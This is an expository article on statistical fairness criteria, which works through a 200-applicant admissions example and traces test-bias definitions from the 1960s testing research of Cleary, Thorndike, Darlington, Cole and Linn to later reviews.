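# Fairness definitions and their surveys, from the test research of the 1960s to machine learning

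## What a fairness criterion is and why there are so many

A fairness criterion is a formal condition that a score or a decision must meet to count as fair under one definition. Most criteria concern selection, as when colleges choose among applicants, banks choose among borrowers, or judges decide which defendants to hold before trial. In each case someone uses a test or a statistical model to predict how a person will perform or behave, and then acts on the prediction. Researchers in educational and employment testing began to write down such criteria in the 1960s, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and computer scientists took up the problem for machine learning from the late 2000s. By 2018 computer scientists had more than twenty definitions and no clear agreement on which to apply where, according to *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018).

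The list is long partly because some entries duplicate others, as shown below. But the question "is this selection fair?" can also have several different answers, each correctly computed, as even a small example shows.

### One admissions round

Suppose a college gives an entrance test to 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and admits everyone who scores above a cutoff. Suppose it also knows which of the 200 would succeed if admitted. No real college knows this, because it never sees how the applicants it rejects would have done.

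In group 1, 50 of the 100 applicants would succeed. The college admits 50 applicants from this group, 40 of whom succeed. In group 2, 20 of the 100 applicants would succeed, and the college admits 32, 16 of whom succeed.

People can judge the same admissions decisions by different figures, all of them correct. An applicant from group 2 can object that the college admitted half of group 1 but less than a third of group 2. The admissions office can answer that, in each group, it admitted four out of five of the applicants who would succeed. A lecturer may notice that one in five admitted students from group 1 fails, compared with one in two from group 2.

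The notation here is from *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019). A is the group, the people who share a value of a demographic variable such as race or sex. Y is the target, the outcome the test is supposed to predict, with Y = 1 for success and Y = 0 for failure. R is the test score, and D is the decision based on it, with D = 1 for admission. The base rate is the share of a group with Y = 1, so it is 0.5 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2.

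Each person has one of four possible results, depending on the decision and the target, and the table of these results is called the confusion matrix. A true positive is someone the college admits who succeeds, and a false positive is someone it admits who fails. A false negative is someone it rejects who would have succeeded, and a true negative is someone it rejects who would have failed.

| | Group 1, would succeed | Group 1, would fail | Group 2, would succeed | Group 2, would fail |
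|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 16 (true positives) | 16 (false positives) |
| Rejected | 10 (false negatives) | 40 (true negatives) | 4 (false negatives) | 64 (true negatives) |

"Positive" is only a label for one of the two values. In lending or criminal justice the positive outcome is often the bad one, such as default or rearrest, and then a false positive harms the person instead of helping them. The textbook chapter *Classification* lists this reversal as a frequent source of confusion.

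Every rate in common use is a ratio of counts from this table, and the rates differ in which people the denominator includes. In symbols, each rate is a conditional probability, P(event | condition), where the condition specifies those people.

| Rate | Event, out of condition | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | admitted, out of all applicants | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| True positive rate | admitted, out of those who would succeed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
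| False positive rate | admitted, out of those who would fail | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value | would succeed, out of those admitted | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Negative predictive value | would fail, out of those rejected | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The false positive rate in group 2 is 0.2, because 16 of the 80 people who would fail are admitted. It is easily confused with the false discovery rate, the share of admitted people who fail, which is one half in this group. The false discovery rate equals 1 minus the positive predictive value.

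How can the test make errors at the same rates in both groups and still leave admission meaning such different things? The base rate does the work. If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then

positive predictive value = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

The share of admitted people who succeed is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 in group 1 and 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5 in group 2. Group 2 has many more people who would fail and fewer who would succeed, so the same 20 per cent error rate produces a larger share of failures among those admitted.

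### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for cases like this one, but *Classification* reduces them to essentially three. Each requires some quantity to be equal across groups. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

Independence requires the decision to be statistically unrelated to group, written D ⊥ A, or R ⊥ A for a score. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal selection rates, which many authors call demographic parity. The college fails it because its selection rates are 0.50 for one group and 0.32 for the other. The usual argument for independence is that all groups have an equal claim to the places. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives a more practical argument. The target, Y, may be badly measured, or measured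 worse for one group than for another, and a criterion that ignores Y is not affected by that error.

Because independence ignores Y, though, a college can satisfy it by admitting people who are unlikely to succeed. The college could equalise its selection rates by admitting 18 of the 68 people it rejected from group 2, chosen at random. On average, about one of the 18 would succeed. Selection rates would then be 0.50 in both groups, but the share of admitted students from group 2 who succeed would drop from 0.5 to about 0.34. An employer can likewise satisfy independence by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which leaves the second group with a poor track record.

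Separation requires the decision to be unrelated to group among people with the same actual outcome: D ⊥ A | Y, or R ⊥ A | Y for a score. For decisions, this means that the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both equal across groups, and the criterion is also commonly called equalized odds. The college meets it exactly. Separation treats the target as the measure of who has a claim to a place, so a group with fewer successful members may fairly receive fewer places. The criterion therefore depends on the target being measured fairly. If the college's own grading is unfair to group 2, some people in the "would fail" column do not belong there, and equal error rates computed from that column are weak evidence of fairness.

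Sufficiency requires that, among people with the same decision or score, the actual outcome is unrelated to group (Y ⊥ A | D, or Y ⊥ A | R). For decisions, this means both predictive values must be equal across groups. The college fails this criterion because admitted students have an 80 per cent chance of success in group 1 and a 50 per cent chance in group 2, so an admitted student's group still helps predict whether the student will succeed.

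Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that swapping R and Y in the formula for separation gives the formula for sufficiency. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that grouping people by outcome is closer to the view of those being judged, who want the same chance as others who turn out as they do. Grouping people by decision is the view of the decision-maker, who has only the score to go on when choosing. This describes the admissions office and the lecturer fairly well, except that the office defends itself with the applicants' criterion; an institution can cite whichever rate comes out equal.

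The college could not satisfy both criteria by trying harder. The formula for the positive predictive value shows that if two groups have equal error rates but unequal base rates, their positive predictive values will differ. Computer scientists later proved the conflict in general form.

### Scores, decisions and degrees

The three conditions apply to scores as well as to decisions, and a system can pass at one level and fail at the other. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, a share r of the people with score r have the positive outcome. Suppose everyone above the cutoff scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and both scores are calibrated in both groups. If the admitted students from group 1 are split evenly between the two scores and those from group 2 all score 0.6, then 75 per cent of the admitted students from group 1 succeed but only 60 per cent of those from group 2, although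 each score means the same thing in both groups. This is why *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns against treating calibration and equal positive predictive values as interchangeable. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) locates unfairness in the decision rather than the prediction, arguing that only decisions change anything for the people concerned. That seems right about harm, but checking a score by itself can still be useful, since calibration does not depend on where the cutoff lies.

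A criterion is either met or not, while a fairness measure is a number for how far a criterion is met or violated. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes these measures as continuous scores computed by comparing a rate across groups. For independence, the college could report a difference of 0.18 between selection rates or a ratio of 0.64. It would still fail a relaxed version that accepts any ratio of at least 0.8, which some authors connect with the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of discrimination law. Each choice of rate, of difference or ratio, and of tolerance produces another definition.

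All these criteria use only the eight counts in the first table, so they are easy to check but cannot show why the counts are as they are. The table would be the same whether the gap in base rates came from worse schools, hostile teachers at the college, or the way the college records success.

Individual fairness, another kind of criterion, requires that people who are similar in the relevant respects be treated similarly, whatever their group. Testing it takes more than counts of this sort, because somebody must first say who is similar to whom. It can also conflict with the group criteria. If the college reached equal selection rates by setting a lower cutoff for group 2, two applicants with nearly the same score, one from each group, could get different decisions. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates this conflict with near neighbours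 who fall on opposite sides of group-specific thresholds. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that group criteria dominate the literature and that no single measure of individual fairness stands out.

### The idea and the formula

The arithmetic explains how there can be many criteria, but not why people defend different ones. The most useful distinction for explaining this is between a construct and its operationalisation, which Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought into the debate from the social sciences in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct is an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as ability, risk or socioeconomic status. An operationalisation is the step from the construct to something that can be computed from data.

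The step always involves assumptions. Even measuring height requires deciding whether shoes count, and for a wheelchair user sitting height may matter more than standing height. Socioeconomic status is harder to measure. Income is a common stand-in, but a student from a rich family may have almost none. Income can also be miscalculated. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, whose system counted the wages a claimant received in a rolling one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could be treated as earning £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

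The college has already taken such a step in the column headings. "Would succeed" might mean passing the first year, graduating, or reaching some grade average, and the choice would change which cell some people fall in. Fairness is also a construct, and each criterion is one way to operationalise it. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) adds that the idea behind the formula is typically equality, which leaves open what should be equal.

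Two people can disagree about a formula for different reasons. If both think that groups should receive places in proportion to their numbers, they may still argue over whether to report a ratio or a difference, which is a disagreement about measurement. If one thinks that applicants who would succeed deserve the same chance of admission, while the other thinks that admission should mean the same thing for everyone, they disagree about what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach hold that the well-known disputes over fairness definitions are about values, and that conducting them in mathematics excludes the people the systems affect. Narayanan (2018), in *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, likewise traces the growing number of definitions to a complex and shifting social understanding of fairness. Older principles do not settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic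 Fairness* entry observes that "treat like cases alike" supports both sides, because people can be alike in how they turn out or in the score they receive.

This account is persuasive for the dispute between separation and sufficiency, but it explains less well why there are so many definitions. *Classification* ends with a dictionary of 19 named criteria. It labels eight as equivalent to one of the three basic conditions and the other eleven as relaxations.

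Lecturers at the University of Washington teach students that no one definition of fairness is the right one and that all of them are valid. The first claim is a reasonable summary of the field's position, but the second goes further than the arithmetic supports, because a definition can be exact and still be a poor account of fairness.

### What a catalogue is for

A catalogue is a survey, review or tutorial that lists fairness criteria and sorts them. Its most basic use is to show readers when two names stand for the same condition. Mitchell and colleagues complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" and rewrote the definitions in one set of symbols. Verma and Rubin instead applied each definition to the same case, as the admissions round does here on a smaller scale.

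Comparing the definitions does not show which is best, and Mitchell and colleagues did not try to choose one. They gave as much care to the choices that come before any formula: what goal the selection serves, who is in the population, and which decisions are available. A college that could offer a preparatory year would face a different problem from one that can only admit or reject. If a college advertises mainly in schools that few members of group 2 attend, the unfairness has already happened by the time the 200 applications arrive, and none of the rates computed from them will reveal it.

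## 1964 to 1973: test researchers propose rival definitions

### The Motorola case and the Civil Rights Act

In July 1963 Leon Myart, a Black man with training in radio and television repair, applied for a production-line job at a Motorola plant outside Chicago. A receptionist gave him a five-minute written test of general ability. Motorola required a score of six before it would consider an applicant further. It recorded a four for Myart and never contacted him. Myart complained to the Illinois Fair Employment Practices Commission, and in February 1964 the commission's hearing examiner ruled against the company. The examiner concluded that Myart had passed, and also ordered Motorola to stop using the test, on the ground that it did not give "culturally deprived" applicants an equal opportunity to qualify.

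Kovarsky (1966), in *The Harlequinesque Motorola Decision and Its Implications*, regretted the order about the test, since the examiner had no need of it after deciding that Myart passed. The commission dropped the order on review but still held that Motorola had entered a false score in order to discriminate. The Illinois Supreme Court then reversed the commission for want of evidence. Motorola had destroyed the answer sheet, and nobody could prove what Myart had scored. (Hutchinson and Mitchell write that the court found Myart had passed, but that was the commission's finding, which the court overturned.)

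By then the examiner's order had affected federal law. The Senate was debating the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and several senators feared that, like the order, it would outlaw every test on which white applicants did better than Black applicants. Senator Tower of Texas proposed an amendment to protect "professionally developed ability tests". Opponents objected that it would let an employer use any test a professional had designed, and the Senate voted it down. Two days later Tower offered a second version, which became section 703(h) of the Act. It protects such tests unless the employer designs, intends or uses them to discriminate. The US Supreme Court recounted this history in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), reprinted by FindLaw.

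So employers could go on testing, but the Act gave no method for telling a test that an employer used to discriminate from one that measured ability and happened to favour one group. In 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces this part of the Act, said that a test must fairly measure the skills a particular job requires. In 1970 it demanded data showing that scores predict, or correlate with, important parts of the work. This made the question a statistical one and shifted attention from individuals to groups. Camilli (2006) notes in *Test fairness* that the Act protects individuals, but the evidence for a violation concerns groups, and discrimination can be demonstrable for a group without being demonstrable for any one member. Myart's case, by contrast, was a dispute over one man's score, and group statistics could not have settled it.

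### Errors of prediction

T. Anne Cleary worked at Educational Testing Service, which produced the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) for American college applicants. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased for a group if its predictions for that group show "consistent nonzero errors". The predictions come from a regression line, the straight line that best predicts the target Y, here college grades, from the score R. If the line for all students is Ŷ = c + bR, the test is unbiased for a group when the average of Y − Ŷ among the group's members is zero at every score.

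Suppose the line predicts a grade average of 2.4 for everyone who scores 500. If Black students with that score later average 2.7, and a similar gap appears at other scores, the test is biased against them. If they average 2.1, the test is biased in their favour. Cleary thought "unfair" described the first case better than the second.

Earlier studies had found that the SAT predicted grades at predominantly Black colleges about as well as it did elsewhere, but a 1963 study by Clark and Plotkin raised doubts about its predictive value for Black students at integrated colleges. In their sample, SAT scores did not distinguish the students who graduated from those who dropped out. Cleary suspected that the students were too highly selected for a relationship to show, but thought the discrepancy deserved investigation.

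Finding a sample was hard because most colleges kept no record of race. Administrators and teachers tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and some colleges turned out to have too few to analyse. At the first of the three colleges that Cleary studied, a state-supported college in the east with about 5,000 male students, two people independently classified each student from the identification photographs in the school files, and a third judge settled disagreements. Cleary compared the results with a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and reclassified one student because of it. Five students whom the judges had classified as Black were not on the list, but they stayed in the sample after their photographs were checked again. The group comparisons in the rest of this report depend on classifications of this kind. Robert Guion, a psychologist who studied employment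 tests, complained in the same year that science had no clear standard for sorting people into races.

Cleary then compared all the Black students at that college with two samples of white students. One sample was random, and the other matched the Black students on curriculum and year, because grades may not be comparable across curricula. Cleary predicted grades from SAT scores, plus high-school class rank where the college had it, and tested whether the groups' regression lines differed.

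At the two eastern colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the lines. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed, and the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. By Cleary's definition, the SAT was therefore slightly biased in favour of Black students at that college. The samples were small (148 Black students at the second college), so the results from the eastern colleges are weaker evidence of an unbiased test than they may seem, and Cleary drew no general conclusion from three colleges. Cleary published the study as a journal article in 1968. Professional standards for testing later adopted its definition of bias, which Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) describe as highly influential.

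Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, repeated the comparison at thirteen integrated institutions. At many of them, a single equation could not be used for both groups. But when Temp applied the equation for white students to Black students, it predicted performance about equal to or higher than their actual performance. Because results varied between institutions, Temp urged each admissions office to study its own students.

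These findings were evidence against the fear that the SAT understated Black students' ability, at least if college grades measure that ability fairly. Cleary's definition assumes that they do. If lecturers marked Black students too harshly, those students' grades would fall below the prediction, and the test would look biased in their favour. Hutchinson and Mitchell mention the possibility that the SAT is biased, but less so than the grades.

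### Equal chances and equal risk

Under Guion's 1966 definition, unfair discrimination in hiring occurs when people who are equally likely to succeed at a job are not equally likely to get it. In practice this is usually close to Cleary's idea, but it compares individuals and does not mention groups. It also depends on each applicant's probability of success, which nobody can observe. An employer learns only whether the workers it hired succeeded, so the probability has to be estimated with a model.

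In 1971 Einhorn and Bass proposed that selection is fair when the person who only just gets the job has the same risk of failure in either group. The employer first chooses a pass mark for job performance, Yp, and the lowest chance of success it will accept, say 70 per cent. Actual performance scatters around the regression line, and the standard error of estimate, σ, measures how widely. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, about 70 per cent of people do better than half a standard error below their predicted performance. So the employer should accept applicants whose predicted performance is at least half a standard error above the pass mark. It finds the test score that corresponds to this prediction in each group separately and uses those two scores as cutoffs.

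Nancy Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program, named this "the employer's model" and pointed out that a group can lose places because others have failed to build a good test for it. Suppose the pass mark is 2.0. If σ is 0.4 in one group, its members need a predicted performance of about 2.2. If the test predicts less well in another group, so that σ is 0.8, its members need about 2.4. The group with the larger σ needs the higher prediction as long as the employer wants better than even odds. Selecting by predicted performance alone, which Cole called the regression model, tends to have a similar effect. A weak test gives a flat regression line, which puts everyone's predicted performance near the group's average, so few members reach a high cutoff.

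Another response to a weak test is to stop using it. A New York University study, quoted by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights in the late 1960s, advised employers not to use a test for an ethnic group in which the scores had little to do with job performance, because superior workers in that group would have no better chance of selection than poor ones.

### Places in proportion to success

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a common regression line does not guarantee each group a fair share of places. He proposed setting the cutoffs so that each group receives places in proportion to the number of its members who would reach an acceptable level of performance. If 50 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. In confusion-matrix terms, the number of people selected divided by the number who would succeed, (TP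 + FP) / (TP + FN), must be equal across groups.

The college in the earlier example fails this test. It admits 50 applicants from group 1, where 50 would succeed, and 32 from group 2, where only 20 would, so the ratios of admitted applicants to those who would succeed are 1 and 1.6. By Thorndike's definition, the college is too generous to group 2, even though that group has the lower selection rate and could complain about it. To comply while still filling 82 places, the college would have to admit about 59 people from group 1 and 23 from group 2.

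Thorndike knew that this criterion clashed with Cleary's, and wrote that a definition based on individual predictions and one based on the results of whole groups "will always be in conflict". He also admitted that the discussion up to then had assumed a perfectly relevant and unbiased measure of performance, which no college or employer has.

### Darlington's four conditions

"Always" is nearly right. In the same year Richard Darlington put the rival definitions into one form by writing each as a condition on three correlations. Write ρ(A,R) for the correlation between group and score, ρ(A,Y) for group and target, and ρ(R,Y) for score and target. The four conditions, as Hutchinson and Mitchell set them out, are:

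1. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y). Once the score is known, group adds nothing to the prediction of the target. This is Cleary's definition.
2. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y). The groups differ on the test exactly as much as they differ on the target. This is Thorndike's.
3. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y). Once the target is known, group adds nothing to the prediction of the score. Darlington's reason was causal: ability should affect the score, and group should have no further effect of its own.
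4. ρ(A,R) = 0. The groups do not differ on the test at all.

(The translation of the first three definitions into correlations is exact only under assumptions about how the variables are distributed, as Hutchinson and Mitchell note.)

Darlington drew a graph for the case where ρ(A,Y) is 0.2, a modest difference between the groups in actual performance. The table gives the correlation between group and score that each condition requires in this case, for tests of different quality.

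| Condition | ρ(R,Y) = 0.5 | ρ(R,Y) = 0.8 | ρ(R,Y) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cleary) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 (Thorndike) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a test of ordinary quality, condition 1 requires a gap between the groups' scores four times as large as condition 3 does. As the test gets worse, the gap required by condition 1 grows and the gap required by condition 3 shrinks. If the test's correlation with the target drops below 0.2, no test can meet condition 1, because it would require a correlation above 1.

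The first three conditions agree only if the test predicts perfectly (ρ(R,Y) = 1) or the groups do not differ on the target (ρ(A,Y) = 0). Setting the first condition equal to the second gives ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y) = ρ(A,Y), which has only these two solutions, and setting the second equal to the third gives the same two. Otherwise, a test that satisfies one of the three conditions violates the other two. No test predicts perfectly, and there is much less to argue about when groups perform equally well. Condition 2 is the geometric mean of conditions 1 and 3, so it always lies between them, but Darlington did not take this as a reason to recommend it, warning that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

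Darlington rejected all four and wanted to replace "cultural fairness" with "cultural optimality". He proposed that the selecting institution first decide how much it values admitting members of the minority group and express this as a number k, in units of the target, meaning that a minority applicant who will perform at level Y is as desirable as a majority applicant who will perform at Y + k. Let C be 0 for minority and 1 for majority applicants. The institution then predicts Y − kC instead of Y and takes the applicants with the highest predictions. If k is 0, this is ordinary selection by predicted performance. Statistics cannot determine k, and Darlington's point was that institutions should set it openly as a matter of policy.

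### Those who would succeed, and those who get in

Cole argued that applicants who would succeed if selected deserve the same chance of selection whatever group they belong to. This requires P(R above the cutoff | Y above the pass mark) to be equal across groups, which means equal true positive rates. Cole called this the equal opportunity model and published it as a journal article in 1973. The college with its 200 applicants satisfies it. Cole's rule is related to Darlington's third condition, because both look at the score among people whose performance is known, but Cole based it on a claim about what applicants are owed and did not need a theory of causes.

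Linn (1973), in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, reviewed the competing models and added the reverse condition, that the share of selected people who succeed should be equal across groups. This condition requires equal positive predictive values, and the college fails it. Linn did not advocate the condition. It is easily confused with Einhorn and Bass's rule, which equalises the risk for the last person admitted, while Linn's condition concerns the average over everyone admitted.

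### One hundred places

Cole worked through five invented cases to find out how much the choice of definition mattered. In each, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places.

Case B, which Cole took from Thorndike, is the most instructive because the test is fair by Cleary's definition. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for the majority and −1 for the minority. Score and performance correlate at 0.5, and one regression line fits both groups, with each additional point on the test adding half a point to predicted performance. Minority applicants would therefore perform half a point lower on average. The pass mark for performance is the majority's average, which 50 per cent of the majority and 30.85 per cent of the minority would reach.

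Under the regression model, the college takes the 100 applicants with the highest predictions. Both groups share one regression line, so they have the same cutoff, a score of 0.71. The college admits 23.9 per cent of the majority and 4.5 per cent of the minority. The employer's model gives the same result here because the scatter around the line is also the same in both groups. An applicant at the cutoff has a 66 per cent chance of success in either group.

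Thorndike's rule uses only the two base rates. Their ratio is 0.3085 / 0.5 = 0.617, so the minority's selection rate must be 0.617 times the majority's rate, s. Solving 400s + 100 × 0.617s = 100 gives s = 0.217. The college therefore admits 21.7 per cent of the majority and 13.4 per cent of the minority, which requires separate cutoffs of 0.78 and 0.11.

Without such a shortcut, Cole's own rule requires trial and error. One picks a cutoff for the minority, uses tables of the bivariate normal distribution to find the share of potentially successful minority applicants it admits, and then finds the majority cutoff that admits the same share. One adjusts both cutoffs until they fill exactly 100 places. The resulting cutoffs are −0.02 for the minority and 0.81 for the majority. They admit 32 per cent of the potentially successful applicants in each group, and 16.4 per cent of all minority applicants.

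For Darlington's method, Cole set k at 0.5. Half a point of performance corresponds to one point on the test, so the cutoff is one point higher for the majority, at 0.84, than for the minority, at −0.16. The groups' average scores also differ by one point, so the college admits 20 per cent of each group. The selection rates are equal only because this k happens to equal the average difference in performance between the groups.

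For each of the other rules, the last column of the table shows the exchange rate k that would have produced its pair of cutoffs.

| Rule | Minority cutoff | Majority cutoff | Minority admitted | Majority admitted | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression and employer's models | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0 |
| Thorndike | 0.11 | 0.78 | 13.3% | 21.6% | about 0.33 |
| Cole | −0.02 | 0.81 | 16.4% | 20.9% | about 0.42 |
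| Darlington, k = 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 20% | 20% | 0.5 |

Cole criticised Darlington's method because it involves deciding in advance to favour a group. But as the column shows, Cole's own rule lowers the performance required of minority applicants in Case B almost as much as Darlington's does. Cole derives this concession from a principle about applicants, whereas Darlington leaves it to whoever runs the college.

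An unbiased test can still need a concession, because a single cutoff is harsh on minority applicants who would succeed. Cole's distributions imply that it admits only about 10 per cent of them, compared with about 37 per cent of the majority applicants who would succeed. With an imperfect test, the regression line that predicts performance from the score differs from the one that predicts the score from performance, which Thorndike mentioned only briefly. Borsboom and colleagues also stress this difference and credit Darlington with the observation. In Case B, majority and minority applicants with the same score perform equally well on average, yet among applicants who would perform equally well, those from the minority score 0.75 points lower. The test is therefore unbiased for the college, which starts from the score, but it puts minority applicants who would succeed at a disadvantage.

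Under the single cutoff, about 76 per cent of the admitted majority students succeed, compared with about 73 per cent of the admitted minority students, because the minority students who clear the cutoff mostly clear it by a smaller margin. Linn's condition requires the two figures to be equal, so the college would have to raise the cutoff for minority applicants and admit even fewer than 4.5 per cent of them.

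Thorndike's 13.3 per cent depends on the pass mark, which somebody has to choose. If the college in Case B raised the pass mark by one standard deviation, 15.9 per cent of the majority and 6.7 per cent of the minority would qualify, and the minority's selection rate would fall to about 9.5 per cent. If the college instead lowered the mark by one standard deviation, the rate would rise to about 17 per cent, with the same applicants and the same scores. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* proves that, under the usual assumptions about the distributions, a suitable pass mark makes any disparity between majority and minority selection consistent with the standard. An institution that wanted to keep its present admissions could look for the pass mark that justifies them. Cole's rule and the employer's model also need a pass mark, and all three count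 a bare pass and a brilliant performance as the same success, as Cole acknowledged.

### When the test predicts badly

Many writers on test bias had worried about a different situation, Case A in Cole's report, in which minority applicants perform better than majority applicants with the same score. Using the majority's line to predict everyone's performance would then underrate the minority applicants. If the college uses a separate line for each group, nearly all the rules admit 20 per cent of each, and only Darlington's, which deliberately favours the minority, admits more minority applicants. Researchers such as Cleary and Temp had seldom found Case A. They had found either similar lines for both groups with lower minority averages, as in Case B, or lines that differed to the minority's disadvantage.

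In Case D the minority's line is both lower and flatter, and 15.9 per cent of minority applicants could succeed. The regression and employer's models select no minority applicants, because none has a high enough prediction. Cole's rule selects about 17 per cent of them, slightly more than the share who could succeed. When a test barely distinguishes strong from weak applicants, selecting a fair share of the strong ones requires selecting many of the weak ones too.

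In Case C, the groups have the same averages and the same spread, and differ only in how well the test predicts. Selection by prediction admits very few minority applicants, while Cole's rule admits a larger proportion of the minority than of the majority. Cole thought this was right because the institution chose the test and can look for a better one, so it should bear the consequences of a poor one. The rule has no built-in preference for minorities. When Cole swapped the two groups' data in Cases B to E, selection by prediction became unfair to the majority by the same standard.

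Cole then calculated how the change would affect the share of admitted people who succeed. Across the five cases, this share differed little between the models. The largest drops from the employer's model to the equal opportunity model were from 0.88 to 0.81 in Case C and from 0.81 to 0.75 in Case D. In Case B, the loss was about one success per hundred places. Cole concluded that colleges and employers should adopt the equal opportunity model in many situations, and thought the applicant's claim especially strong where each place does not require a prohibitive investment.

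These averages combine two groups with different success rates. In Case D, the majority students face a higher cutoff than before and would succeed at least 81 per cent of the time. If the overall rate is 75 per cent, at most about half of the 17 minority students would succeed. Cole insisted that equal opportunity should mean the chance to succeed, not the chance to fail, and warned that quotas and Darlington's method could cause large-scale failure. Cole's own rule could do the same if the test is poor enough. Whether admitting students at those odds still helps them depends on how much failure would harm them, which none of these models includes.

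### The test or its use

Part of the disagreement was about what "fair" describes. Hutchinson and Mitchell observe that for Cleary and Darlington bias is a property of the test, while for Thorndike, Cole and Linn fairness is a property of how somebody uses it. They connect Cleary's view with Cleary's employer. A company that writes a test for thousands of colleges cannot know who will apply to each or how many places each has, so it can only try to write a better test. A college cannot change the test, but it can move the cutoffs.

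On this reading, Case B contains no contradiction. The test is unbiased, but using it with a single cutoff is unfair by the standards of Thorndike and Cole. Under Thorndike's rule, the two cutoffs in Case B are 0.67 points apart when the college has 100 places. If it had 300 places for the same 500 applicants, they would be only about 0.36 points apart. With either number of places, the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition.

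In practice, Cleary's definition of a good test can become a rule for selecting people. When the regression lines differ between groups, a college that accepts the definition must decide what to do. According to Cole, the regression model's remedy is to use a separate equation for each group. This changes how the college uses the test and affects who is admitted, an effect that Cleary's study of the SAT did not examine.

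Linn held that a test's fairness depends on its specific use, and treated fairness separately from why groups score differently, a question the psychologist Anne Anastasi thought no test score could answer. The Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Griggs*. The employer, Duke Power, had previously employed Black workers only in its lowest-paid department. From 1965, workers there could transfer to a better-paid department if they had finished high school or passed both a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. Both were professional tests, but the company had never studied whether they were related to the jobs. The Court's opinion, reprinted by FindLaw, held that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract", so the same test could be lawful for one job and unlawful for another. The Court did not choose among the statistical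 definitions, but it added that Congress had not ordered employers to prefer the less qualified because of minority origins. An employer could more easily reconcile that statement with Guion's proposal of equal treatment for equal predictions than with the separate cutoffs of Thorndike or Cole.

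## 1974 to 2008: the first reviews and the failure to agree on one definition

By the end of 1973, a college that wanted to select students fairly could choose among half a dozen rules, which would often have admitted different people. Ronald Flaugher of Educational Testing Service wrote an early catalogue of these rules for readers without statistics. *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973), published in *Educational Researcher* the following year, explains the models of Cleary, Thorndike, Cole and Darlington. It mainly distinguishes bias in a test's questions from fairness in how somebody uses the test, since a college can use a biased test fairly or an unbiased one unfairly.

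A few years later, the list of definitions was longer and less tidy. *The Many Definitions of Test Bias* (Flaugher, 1977) lists several reasons people called a test biased: two groups had different averages, its questions used sexist language, or they mistook an achievement test for an aptitude test. Some of these complaints were about people misreading scores. Flaugher thought that research on individual test questions, and on whether tests predict better for some groups than for others, had been disappointing. Work on selection models and on biased measures of success had at least led researchers "to examine our own value systems".

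### A rule and its converse

The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted most of its March 1976 issue to bias in selection. Darlington, Linn and Cole contributed. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick compared the existing models in *An Evaluation of Some Models for Culture-Fair Selection* and pointed out that several of them use only half the available information.

Thorndike's rule distributes admissions in proportion to the number of people in each group who would succeed. A college could equally well distribute rejections in proportion to the number who would fail. At the college with 200 applicants and 82 places, Thorndike's rule gives about 59 places to group 1 and 23 to group 2. The college then rejects 41 people from group 1, where 50 would fail, and 77 from group 2, where 80 would fail. An applicant from group 2 could complain that the college rejects almost as many people from that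 group as would fail, but noticeably fewer than would fail from group 1. If the college distributed its 118 rejections in proportion instead, it would admit about 55 people from group 1 and 27 from group 2. The two versions agree only if the groups have the same base rate or the number of places equals the number of applicants who would succeed.

Petersen and Novick paired two other conditions with a converse in the same way.

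| Condition | What must be equal across groups | Converse |
|---|---|---|
| Thorndike | number admitted, divided by number who would succeed | number rejected, divided by number who would fail |
| Cole | share admitted, among those who would succeed | share rejected, among those who would fail |
| Linn | share who succeed, among those admitted | share who would fail, among those rejected |

Cole's condition and its converse together make up separation, and Linn's condition and its converse make up sufficiency. A college with a fixed number of places and one cutoff per group usually cannot meet both a condition and its converse. The example college meets Cole's condition and its converse only because the numbers in the example make its error rates equal across groups.

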